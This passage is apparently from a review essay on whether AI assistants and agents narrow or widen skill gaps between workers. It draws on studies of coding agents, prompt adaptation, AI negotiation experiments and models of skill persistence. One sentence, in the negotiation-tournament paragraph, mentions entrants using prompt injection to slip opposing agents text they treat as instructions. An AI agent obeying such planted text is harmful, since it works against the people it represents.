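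Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied activity on the code-sharing site GitHub around the ban. If ChatGPT had been helping experienced programmers more, losing it should have narrowed their lead over beginners. Cruces and colleagues group the study with those that found larger benefits for experienced users, but they also describe the gap as widening in favour of experienced users after the ban. Taken literally, a widening gap would suggest that ChatGPT had been narrowing it. Experienced programmers may also have been better at getting around the ban, so the study is weak evidence for either side.

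### Results from coding agents

Most of these studies tested AI that answers questions or makes suggestions. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little instruction at each step, so its user does less of the work and more of the directing and checking. The first field results suggest that expertise helps with both.

*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter RDEL, summarises a study in which Suproteem Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to a coding platform with eight that did not. After the platform made its agent the default way to generate code, developers merged 39% more changes each week. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced developers had accepted more suggestions than experienced ones.

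Experienced developers may have accepted more of the agent's code because they gave it better instructions, recognised good code more quickly, or gave it easier tasks. Accepting more code does not necessarily mean gaining more from it, so this finding is not enough to conclude that agents widen the skill gaps that earlier AI tools narrowed.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has a similar limitation but a much larger dataset, about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The more a user knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did per instruction. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, reports that 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with more expert users. When the work ran into trouble, novices gave up about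 19% of the time, and others 5% to 7%.

These figures show who succeeds with Claude Code, but levelling and amplification depend on how much each group gains from it. Suppose novices would have completed 1% of these projects without Claude and experts 25%. If their success rates with Claude were 15% and 33%, novices would have gained 14 percentage points and experts 8. The gap would have narrowed even though experts still succeeded more than twice as often. Anthropic also rated expertise from how people behaved in the session, including how precisely they gave instructions and whether they corrected Claude, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

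Anthropic also found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks at broadly similar rates. AI seems to narrow the gap between professional programmers and everyone else, since few accountants could have written the same software alone. But an accountant who knows how the accounts should reconcile can count as an expert on that task without knowing how to program. The agent may have made programming skill less necessary while leaving knowledge of the task as useful as before.

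*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. Experts broke plans into parts, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices pasted and accepted what came back. Expertise mattered more for producing a valid result that the person could defend than for producing something that looked finished. A manager who saw only the finished reports might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had evened out the team's skills.

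### Who has to judge the answer

Dang and Nguyen propose an explanation for the conflicting results. They define judgement burden as the expertise and effort a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. If the AI's answers are reliably good, weaker performers gain most because they receive expertise they lacked. If people have to choose among answers of varying quality, those who already know the subject choose better. *Who the Agent Rewards* reaches much the same conclusion by asking whether the tool or the person supplies the judgement.

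This fits many of the results. A support agent can usually see whether a suggested reply answers the customer's question, and the suggestion is based on what good colleagues do. A Kenyan shopkeeper can't check a business strategy in the same way. It also fits the consultants in Dell'Acqua's study, who did well with GPT-4 on the tasks that suited it and badly on the case that didn't.

Dang and Nguyen tested part of the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. A lecturer used AI to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides for half of the course, and a teaching assistant checked everything before students saw it. Dang and Nguyen compared marks on the two halves of the exam with those of the previous year's students, who had none of this material. Access was associated with an extra 2.34 marks out of 50. About three-quarters of this gain came from the bottom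 fifth of the distribution, and the effect was not significant above 31 marks.

The study can't show that the checking caused the result, because no group received unchecked AI material. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that extra study material of any kind might help weaker students most. Students may also have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. The course is still an example of one expert checking AI output for many less expert people, as an expert programmer can do by writing tests for code.

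How open a task is matters partly because open tasks tend to require more judgement. "What should this business do next?" has many plausible answers, and nobody can quickly test them. But openness is not the only factor. AI narrowed the gap between Cruces's participants, who also had to propose a solution to a business problem. The root cause of their problem was in a report that the assistant already had, whereas an entrepreneur's adviser may not have the most important facts about the business.

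The choice of participants can also change the result. Suppose people need some minimum knowledge to use AI advice safely, and above that minimum, those who know least gain most. A study of a company that hires only people above the minimum will find that AI narrows the gap between workers, while a study of all the small businesses in a town may find that the weakest lose. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb interpret the Kenyan results in roughly this way, as a sign that people need a minimum level of skill to benefit. Cruces's less-educated participants evidently had enough skill for their task, since about half of them found the root cause without AI.

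A gap must also exist before AI can narrow it. Cruces and colleagues mention a British experiment by Matthias Haslberger and colleagues in which people with more education did no better than others when working without AI. Such an experiment can't test whether AI closes an education gap, however much AI helps the participants.

### Why the gap might shrink and then grow

Even with the same people and the same job, the direction may change as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers's simplest model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output depends on her skill at each:

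*Y* = √(*L*₁ × *L*₂)

Because the skills multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more to someone who is good at the other. AI can do the first task with skill *A*, and workers give it to AI only if *A* is higher than their own skill, *L*₁.

Suppose the two tasks are drafting a report and checking it. Ana has a drafting skill of 4 and a checking skill of 9. Ben has a drafting skill of 1 and a checking skill of 4. An AI system can draft but can't check.

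| AI's drafting skill | Ana's output | Ben's output | Difference | Ana's output divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |

Until the AI's drafting skill passes 4, only Ben benefits from using it, and he narrows Ana's lead. After that, both use it and start from equally good drafts, but Ana gains more from each improvement in the AI because she checks better. The difference between their outputs eventually exceeds its original size, but the ratio of Ana's output to Ben's falls to 1.5 and stays there, so whether inequality has grown depends on which measure is used.

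The pattern also depends on Ana being better at both tasks. Suppose instead that her drafting skill is 9 and her checking skill is 4, while Ben's are 1 and 9. Without AI, Ana produces 6 and Ben produces 3. If AI drafts with skill 9, Ana still produces 6, but Ben now produces 9. The difference is still 3, so a researcher who measured only its size would miss that Ben now produces more than Ana. If AI instead checks with skill 9, Ana produces 9 and Ben still produces 3.

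Benzell and Myers therefore want researchers to measure how strongly workers' skills are correlated. Among employed Americans who had taken the SAT, a college entrance exam, they found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal scores. If people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and AI is better than the weakest workers but not the strongest, the model predicts that AI will narrow the gap between workers, which matches most of the early experiments. It also predicts that the gap will start to grow again if AI surpasses the strongest workers at some tasks while other tasks still depend on people.

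Skills may be correlated differently within a single firm than in the whole population. If a firm hires people who are about equally productive overall, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at another, as in the second version of Ana and Ben. A trial in one department could therefore find that an AI system narrows differences between people, even if the same system would widen them across the whole population, or the reverse.

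The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are, so access to AI can't make anyone less productive. It therefore can't explain why struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with an AI mentor, or why consultants followed GPT-4's advice and chose the wrong brand. To explain those cases, the model would have to include people who sometimes hand over a task they would have done better themselves.

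Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar pattern by distinguishing kinds of skill. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a piece of work. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice what could be improved, and payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do with a result once one has it. In one version of their model, the value of a worker's output is:

*V* = *G* × (*α*²*D*²*s*/4 + *θ*/*s*)

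Here *s* is implementation skill, *α* is payoff judgement, *D* is the value of a successful improvement, and *θ* is the quality of the tool. *G* is larger for people who are better at noticing opportunities. The first term in the brackets is what the worker achieves without the tool, and *θ*/*s* is the boost from it. Someone with half the implementation skill gets twice the boost, which tends to level differences between workers. But *G* also multiplies the boost, so people who keep noticing improvements gain more from the same tool, and this tends to amplify differences.

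If implementation skill varies enough between people relative to opportunity judgement, better tools first reduce the spread of *V* and later increase it. If everyone had the same implementation skill, better tools would increase the spread from the start. The formula holds only while people still put in some effort of their own. Once a tool can do all the implementation, only differences in judgement matter.

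Agrawal and colleagues suggest that early AI studies may have covered the phase in which inequality falls, while studies of computers covered a later phase in which it rises. The debating results are consistent with this, since the tool seemed to replace one kind of skill and reward another. This is still a conjecture because none of the studies above followed the same workers through both phases. Another model, in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), includes expertise in AI among workers' skills and also allows inequality to change direction as tools improve.

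### Levelling by experience can hide a gap in directing skill

Most of these studies compare gains by people's earlier performance, education or experience, not by how well they could already direct an AI system. Cruces and colleagues used schooling, Otis and colleagues used earlier business performance, and Daniotti and colleagues used experience. Anand and Idan tried to sort people by skill with AI as well as by grades, but their measure of that skill was unclear.

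Suppose AI raises experienced workers' output by 5% and novices' output by 30% on average, but novices who direct it well gain 50% and those who don't gain 10%. A study that sorts people only by experience would correctly find that AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers, but it would miss the new gap among novices. Riedl and Weidmann's results with ChatBench suggest that this can happen, because people's solo ability mattered less when they used AI, and a partly separate ability to work with it mattered too.

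Experience with AI tools is a better proxy for skill in directing AI than years in a profession. In most of the studies in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, this experience was associated with larger productivity gains, though in some it made no difference. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a two-day industrial trial, inexperience with agents was a major reason for disappointing results. By the second day, the code engineers produced with agents was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, but it still fell short in functionality. Some of the gap between good and poor users may therefore disappear with a little practice, at least when the AI system stays the same.

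## Do better models and agents make the user's skill matter less?

Skill gained with one AI system may not carry over to its replacement, and companies replace their models every few months. A better model could also make skill at directing AI less valuable by working out what a user wants from a vague request. Someone who types only "plan a weekend in Lisbon" might get questions about dates and budget, then a plan as good as an experienced user's. But a better model could also increase the effect of the user's choice of goal. If an AI agent can do a week's work from one instruction, a badly chosen goal wastes that week's work, while a well-chosen one produces far more than it used to.

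### Better model or better prompts?

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, describe the first possibility with a short formula for the quality of a result:

*Q* = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

Here *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the user's skill at writing prompts, *x* is the effort she puts in, and a perfect result scores 1. If each unit of effort costs her *k* and she chooses the amount that leaves her best off, the quality she reaches is:

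*Q** = 1 − *k*/(*θs*)

Suppose *k* is 0.1, one user has a skill of 1 and another has a skill of 0.5. With a model of capacity 0.5, they reach 0.8 and 0.6. With a model of capacity 1, they reach 0.9 and 0.8. The upgrade halves the gap because the better user was already close to the ceiling. If results had no ceiling and their value were *θ* × *s*, the same upgrade would double the gap. So the answer may depend on whether a task has a best possible result, as copying a picture does, or can always be done better.

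In December 2023 Jahani and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture using one of OpenAI's image generators. They randomly gave some people DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3. Everyone had up to 25 minutes, had to try at least ten prompts, and could see the image each prompt produced. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 fee. Software scored how closely each image matched the original.

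People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, the researchers took the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. These old prompts achieved only about half of the improvement. The other half came from what people did differently with the newer model. Their prompts were 24% longer, and the extra words were mostly further description. When the researchers ran these longer prompts on DALL-E 2, they worked no better than the prompts written for it. (The formula misses this behaviour. In the example above, both users would put in less effort after the upgrade.)

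The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation* adds a second experiment, run in summer 2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos for imaginary organisations such as a family brewery in Vermont. A language model judged the logos in pairs. This time about 93% of the improvement came from the better model and 7% from better prompts, and the 7% could be due to chance. The brief already listed what the logo had to include, and many designs would have satisfied it, so people had less to specify.

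Neither share measures how much skill differs between people. If everyone adapts equally well to a new model, better prompts can account for half of the average gain without changing anyone's rank. Jahani and colleagues therefore compared the best and worst results. In both tasks the upgrade improved the worst results most, and the model itself narrowed the gap. They could not detect any effect on the gap from the way people adapted their prompts. This is good evidence of levelling in image generation, although the researchers compared distributions of results and had not measured people's skill beforehand.

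They also tested whether AI could do the prompting. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, apparently because GPT-4 added details that were not in the picture being copied. GPT-4 received only the user's words, so it could add detail to a prompt but could not make it more faithful to the picture. The rewriting made no clear difference to the logos.

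### Do prompting techniques still work?

Much early advice on using chatbots consisted of techniques that anyone could learn from a list, such as telling the model to think step by step or to act as an expert. Several of these techniques have lost much of their value. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking ordinary models to think step by step improved their answers modestly on average but made them more variable. Reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer. Penn Today reports that in a later test of six models on graduate-level questions, telling the model it was an expert did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

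A prompting technique can even become harmful as models improve. According to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), detailed instructions on how to reason can interfere with a stronger model's own way of solving a problem, so a good prompt for GPT-4o may be a poor one for GPT-5. Someone still using a library of prompts they had carefully built in 2024 could have gotten worse results a year later than a beginner who just asked the question.

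The pattern is less consistent across different companies' models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested older and newer models from three companies on the same 195 programming tasks. The table shows the average number of tasks solved over three runs.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Two examples | Right and wrong examples |
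|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 81 | 85 | 90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 75 | 72 |
| Mistral Large | 79 | 76 | 89 | 89 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and differences of two or three tasks may well be due to chance. Still, good examples helped most of the six models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only one. GPT-3.5 with two examples solved more tasks than GPT-4o with a plain request, so in this case a better prompt helped more than a newer model.

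I expect this difference between techniques to last. "Think step by step" is an instruction about how to work, and a company can train its next model to work that way without being asked. But an example of a function's input and output shows what the programmer wants, which may not be clear from the description.

 A better model can ask for that information, but it can't know it in advance.

### Agents that bargain for their authors

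Differences in users' skill are harder to level in bargaining, because any gain one side gets from a better prompt comes at the other's expense. Still, strong models seem to need less help with bargaining. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 negotiated as well as or better than trained business-school students. Adding structure to guide the models' reasoning greatly improved weaker models but helped the strongest much less.

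Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra still found large differences between people in the experiment behind *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for selling and another for buying, and could test them in as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much their agents won, so everyone had the same goal.

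The agents' deals varied at least as much as those people reached by bargaining directly with each other, even though the agents had the same goal and the same information. People most often split the money equally, while the agents' deals were spread more widely.

Each set of instructions faced many opponents, which allowed the researchers to separate the author's influence from luck. The idea can be written as:

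*y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is what seller *i*'s agent wins from buyer *j*'s agent, and *m* is the average. The term *a*ᵢ is how much better seller *i*'s instructions do than the average across all buyers, *b*ⱼ is the same measure for buyer *j* across all sellers, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the rest, including the randomness in a model's replies. If only that randomness mattered, *a* and *b* would be close to zero for everybody.

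According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk by Imas (2026), differences between individuals accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes. In Imas's slides, measured characteristics such as demographics and personality explained 16.9%, and the text of the prompts explained 63%. These shares overlap because a person's character affects what she writes, so they can't be added together. The agents had no information about the sex of the people who wrote their prompts, yet there was a gap between men and women, in the opposite direction from the gap when people bargained for themselves.

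 In both settings, the two sides exchanged offers over several rounds.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. It is essentially directing skill applied to agents. But the 73% covers more than machine fluency. Some people may write good instructions because they know how to bargain, and Bronevetsky lists negotiation experience among the strongest predictors of success. Others may have run more practice rounds.

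The share is also high partly because the experiment removed most other causes of variation. If half of the participants had used a much weaker model, the share might have been lower even if their instructions had differed just as much.

An international tournament described by MIT Sloan adds some evidence that instructions matter. Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all played each other. Some AI-specific techniques were highly effective, including prompt injection, which means slipping the other agent text that it treats as an instruction. Such a technique may stop working when companies fix the weakness, but its inventor has an advantage until then.

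### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to contradict these results. In December 2025 the company set up a week-long market in which 69 employees of its San Francisco office, each with $100 to spend, traded their belongings through AI agents. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, which then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

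Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know that the models differed.

For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

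People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their loss. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. A larger survey might have found a modest preference for Opus. But these participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas people in an ordinary market never see the better deal another agent would have made.

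Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference was because those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

### How both results can be true

Imas and colleagues compared whole sets of instructions, which could differ in opening offers, concessions, arguments and when to walk away, while Anthropic compared people who asked for aggression with people who did not. Aggression is only one feature of a negotiating strategy, and not necessarily a good one, so its failure does not show that instructions in general made no difference.

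Anthropic's finding is also imprecise. A rough calculation from its published estimate suggests that aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3 per item or cost them more than $4. The data therefore can't rule out that the instructions mattered as much as having the better model. And the participants were volunteers from an AI company, who probably differed less in their skill with AI than the general public does.

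The interview may matter most. The Camry sellers had to write a strategy themselves, while Anthropic's employees only had to answer questions. If Claude asked everyone about prices and preferences, it would have drawn out details that less skilled users might have left out, making the finished instructions more alike in quality. In a related essay on Imas's newsletter, *Ghosts of Electricity*, Imas and Rohit Krishnan argue that using AI to elicit people's preferences improves matches. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, but researchers could randomly assign people to write their own instructions or answer an interview, then compare how much the results vary within each group.

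An interview can't give an agent information the seller lacks, though. Someone who undervalues her bike at $40 will tell Claude it's worth $40, and her agent may settle for that. Anthropic's aggressive sellers got higher prices, but they may have owned more valuable things, so the result doesn't prove that asking for more raises the price. If it does, people who know what their belongings are worth will keep an advantage even when a model writes all the instructions.

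The sources also disagree about whether better models help. Imas's slides report that better models made "not much of a difference", whereas in Project Deal the better model clearly won. A negotiator may benefit from being better than the opponent, so if Imas and colleagues upgraded both sides at once, the improvements may have cancelled out. Project Deal is consistent with this, since Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the items were not all the same.

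Some people may also get worse results by directing an agent too closely. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a three-player bargaining game with the same model acting as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that bargained for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them more control, but groups earned the most on average when they could delegate. As agents improve, knowing when to delegate may become a larger part of the user's skill.

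### From skill to purchasing power

If models take over more of the work of writing instructions, the advantage could pass from people who are good with AI to people who can pay for better AI. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, offer a way to describe this. They distinguish three ways in which people's access to agents can differ:

- Availability: whether a person can get and use an agent at all, given its price, the law, the languages it supports and her own digital skills.
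- Quality: how capable, fast and reliable the agent is, which other systems it can use, and how it tends to behave.
- Quantity: how many agents she can run at once.

Sharp and colleagues expect complex delegation to require a good deal of digital literacy in the short run, but they think specialised technical skill may become less important as people can delegate harder tasks in ordinary language. Money may remain important because more capable models usually cost more to run, and harder tasks use more of them. Companies can also reserve better planning, greater reliability or more tools for customers who pay for a premium tier.

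Project Deal is a small example of a gap in agent quality. Suppose a better agent makes its owner $2.50 more on every item and costs an extra $200 a year. A person who trades 20 items a year would lose $150 by paying for it, while a dealer who trades 2,000 would gain $4,800. The dealer would then have the better agent in most of their negotiations, even if both were equally good at directing one. If the person couldn't tell that she was getting worse deals, she would have little reason to upgrade or complain.

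Running more agents could widen the gap further. A company with a hundred agents can try a hundred approaches to a problem at once, while a person with one agent has to try them in turn. This advantage has limits, because very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, and several cheap agents with different tools can sometimes outperform one expensive agent. Someone also has to decide what the agents should do and check what they produce, so running more of them may increase the demand for skill as well as the advantage of having money.

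Whether money can replace skill probably depends on the task. In the logo experiment, people with ordinary prompts got most of the benefit of the better model, so paying for it would have nearly made up for a lack of skill. In the copying experiment, people who paid for the better model but didn't change their prompts would have got only half of the benefit. Skill could not replace the better model in that experiment, because detailed prompts did not improve the results from DALL-E 2, so people with both the money and the skill would have done best.

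Falling prices could keep this from becoming a lasting division. Sharp and colleagues point out that a cheap agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks, even if the most valuable uses still favour people with the best agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues are more hopeful. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), they argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, such as help with challenging an unfair charge or negotiating a contract.

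They also report that many online platforms block AI agents, often without saying so, and that several have changed their terms of service to forbid automated access. This obstacle has little to do with the user's skill or money. A legal standard emerging from Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity would require an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. A shopper could then direct a capable agent well and still be unable to use it on the sites where she most wants to compare prices.

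## Does an early lead in skill grow or fade?

Even if everyone had equally good agents, and every website let those agents in, the people who are best at using AI today might still be the best in five years. That depends on how much of the gap between two people carries over from one year to the next. In the simplest version:

*G*ₜ₊₁ = *r* × *G*ₜ

Here *G*ₜ is the gap in year *t*, and *r* is the persistence factor. Suppose one analyst gets a good result from AI on 64 of every 100 tasks and her colleague on 60, a gap of 4 points. If *r* is 0.7, the gap shrinks to 2.8 points after one year and about 0.7 after five. If *r* is 1.1, it grows to about 6.4 points after five years.

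Practice raises the factor if the analyst who is ahead uses AI more, or learns more each time she does. Harder tasks can also raise it, because if she gets the difficult projects, she will find out where AI fails, which her colleague won't learn from routine work. Catch-up lowers the factor, since her colleague can copy her prompts or ask her for help, and he has easier things left to learn. Obsolescence also lowers it, because the tricks only she knew may be unnecessary with a new model.

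An early lead may grow or fade at different rates in different parts of the skill. Someone could lose a lead in writing prompts within a year but keep a lead in spotting accounting errors for decades. Very few researchers have measured the same people twice, so there are hardly any direct estimates of these rates.

### Six months with Claude

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) uses conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare newer Claude users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. Claude read each conversation and judged whether it had succeeded.

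| Conversations compared | Longer-standing users' lead in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 5 |
| Same narrow task | 3 |
| Same narrow task, model, type of use and country | 4 |

The second row compares people who asked for nearly the same thing, such as a financial model of a particular company. The lead is smaller there, so part of the 5 points came from longer-term users bringing tasks that were more likely to succeed no matter who asked.

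One possible explanation for the rest is that people get better at using Claude with practice. Longer-standing users went back and forth with it more and handed over whole tasks less often. But for each additional year since sign-up, the schooling a reader would need to understand a user's prompts also rose by almost a year, and a year with a chatbot is unlikely to teach people that much. More likely, Claude's early users were better educated, or in more technical jobs, to begin with. This self-selection can remain after all the controls in the table, because a banker and a student may ask for the same financial model.

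Survivorship could produce the same lead even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 60% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and neither group improves. Newcomers then average 55%. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users average 60%, a lead of 5 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since some people keep using a tool that often disappoints them, but Anthropic had no data on users who had left.

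Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Its measure of success also covers only what appears in the conversation, so it can't reflect whether a client later found a mistake in the model. Someone who states exactly what she wants may make success easier to recognise without getting better work.

### Following the same people

Later research at Anthropic has not settled whether an early lead grows or fades. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their conversations, but it did not track whether the same users became more successful over time. In the survey, 68% said they learn more with AI, and people who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic notes that people can report learning more while their skills erode. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed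 the company's employees over time and found that the same person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Better tools could explain that rise without any gain in skill, and the finding does not show whether employees who started ahead stayed ahead.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, come much closer to measuring persistence. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To find people who were probably new to it, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

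Individual users hardly changed over time. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length, and their task completion rate rose by 0% to 2%. Differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as these changes and already existed in people's first conversations. Over the whole period, for example, people who used Copilot on at least 26 days completed summarising tasks 19 percentage points more often than people who used it on ten days or fewer.

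Users also tried roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task by the end. Hicke and Tomlinson cite related work on another collection of chat logs, in which people settled into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. Someone who starts with poor habits may therefore never discover better ones by accident.

If this pattern holds for AI skill in general, the persistence factor is close to 1, and early differences neither grow nor fade. The pattern also makes practice a less likely explanation for the lead of Claude's longer-term users, because the heavy Copilot users were ahead from the start.

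The measure of task completion is weak, however. A small language model labelled the conversations. When two people labelled a sample, they agreed with each other on only 62% of it, and one agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. Many of the "incomplete" conversations had no real task. In some, the user only typed "Hi". Random labelling errors would shrink both the changes over time and the differences between users, so they can't easily explain why the differences were so much larger. But a yes-or-no label would miss the improvement of a user who learned to get better summaries, because her first ones already counted as complete.

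Users also had little to learn, since 62% of Copilot conversations at the start of the period were simple factual lookups. People who use AI for harder work may improve more with practice. Averages could also hide some users who improved and others who got worse.

The Copilot data contain one sign that later users catch up. Users as a group improved about three times as much as individuals did, because people who joined later behaved more like heavy users from the start. They may have learned from friends or from other chatbots. Either way, joining early gave people little advantage over newcomers.

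Anthropic's data on Claude Code also appear to show an early lead persisting. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations ended in verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other occupations. This five-point gap did not change between October 2025 and April 2026, although both groups' success rates rose. However, the groups did not contain exactly the same people throughout, and seven months is a very short time for judging whether a lead lasts. Over that period, a persistence factor of 0.7 a year would have reduced a five-point gap to about 4.1 points, and a factor of 1.1 would have increased it to about 5.3. Only a very precise study could detect that difference, even though over a decade the first factor would shrink the gap and the second would widen it.

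### How relying on AI could split people apart

Because the data cover such short periods, some researchers have used mathematical models to explore what might happen over longer ones. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, describe workers who build skill through effort but put in less effort when AI does more of the work. Workers move up a skill level at a rate that rises with their effort, and they slip down a level at a fixed rate as they forget. In the long run, the number of people at each level settles according to:

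(share at level *k* + 1) ÷ (share at level *k*) = *u*ₖ ÷ *d*

Here *u*ₖ is the rate at which people at level *k* move up, and *d* is the rate at which people move down. Suppose there are three levels and *d* is 1. If the upward rate is 0.5 from the low level and 2 from the middle level, then for every 100 people at the low level there will be 50 in the middle and 100 at the top. Swapping the two upward rates gives 200 people in the middle for every 100 at each end.

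| Upward rate from low level | Upward rate from middle level | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In the first row, skill has polarised, with most people at the top or the bottom. Whether skill polarises depends on who puts in more effort, which in the model depends on verification skill.

Suppose a task needs 1 unit of work. One worker's skill supplies 0.2 of it, and a more skilled worker's supplies 0.5. Without AI, the first makes up the rest with 0.8 units of effort and the second with 0.5. The less skilled worker tries harder and learns faster, as in the second row of the table.

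Now suppose both workers have an AI system that does the whole task 80% of the time and fails completely the other 20%. The burden of effort is half the value of the work it adds. The less skilled worker can't tell when the AI has failed. Any effort she made would be useful only 20% of the time, too rarely to justify the burden, so she makes none. The more skilled worker recognises every failure and does the remaining 0.5 herself in those cases, so her effort averages 0.1. Both now practise less than before, but the more skilled worker practises more than the less skilled one. The upward rates can then follow the first row.

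If everyone could verify equally well, skill in this model would gather around a single level. Polarisation therefore depends on unequal verification skill, and Aouad and colleagues prove only that it can happen, under particular conditions on the AI's reliability and how burdensome effort is. The model also assumes that the ability to verify depends entirely on skill at the task, but in practice a short course in distrusting AI could weaken that link.

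Even with polarisation, people in the model would not have a lasting rank, because they keep moving between levels. If the rates in the first row are per year, people stay at the low level for an average of two years before moving up, and at the high level for one year before moving down. Over a long enough career, everyone would spend about 40% of their time at the high level, much as workers in the imaginary firm took turns receiving the largest bonus. Dividing all the rates by ten would leave the share of people at each level unchanged but lengthen the average stay at the low level to twenty years, which is most of a working life.

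In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) add that polarisation depends on how long people keep to one way of working. In their model, working alone moves a person's unaided skill towards a maximum of 1, and working with AI moves it towards a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0, and two people start at 0.5 and each halve the remaining distance to their limit every three months. After a year, the one who always works alone has a skill of 0.97, and the one who always uses AI has a skill of 0.03. If both switch between working alone and using AI every week, both stay near 0.5.

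In this model, though, everyone who uses AI at a given time gets the same benefit from it, however low their own skill has fallen. So the AI-dependent group would fall behind in what it could do alone, but not necessarily in earnings. Unaided skill matters much more for inequality if people need it to catch the AI's mistakes, as Aouad and colleagues assume.

### What people learn while AI helps

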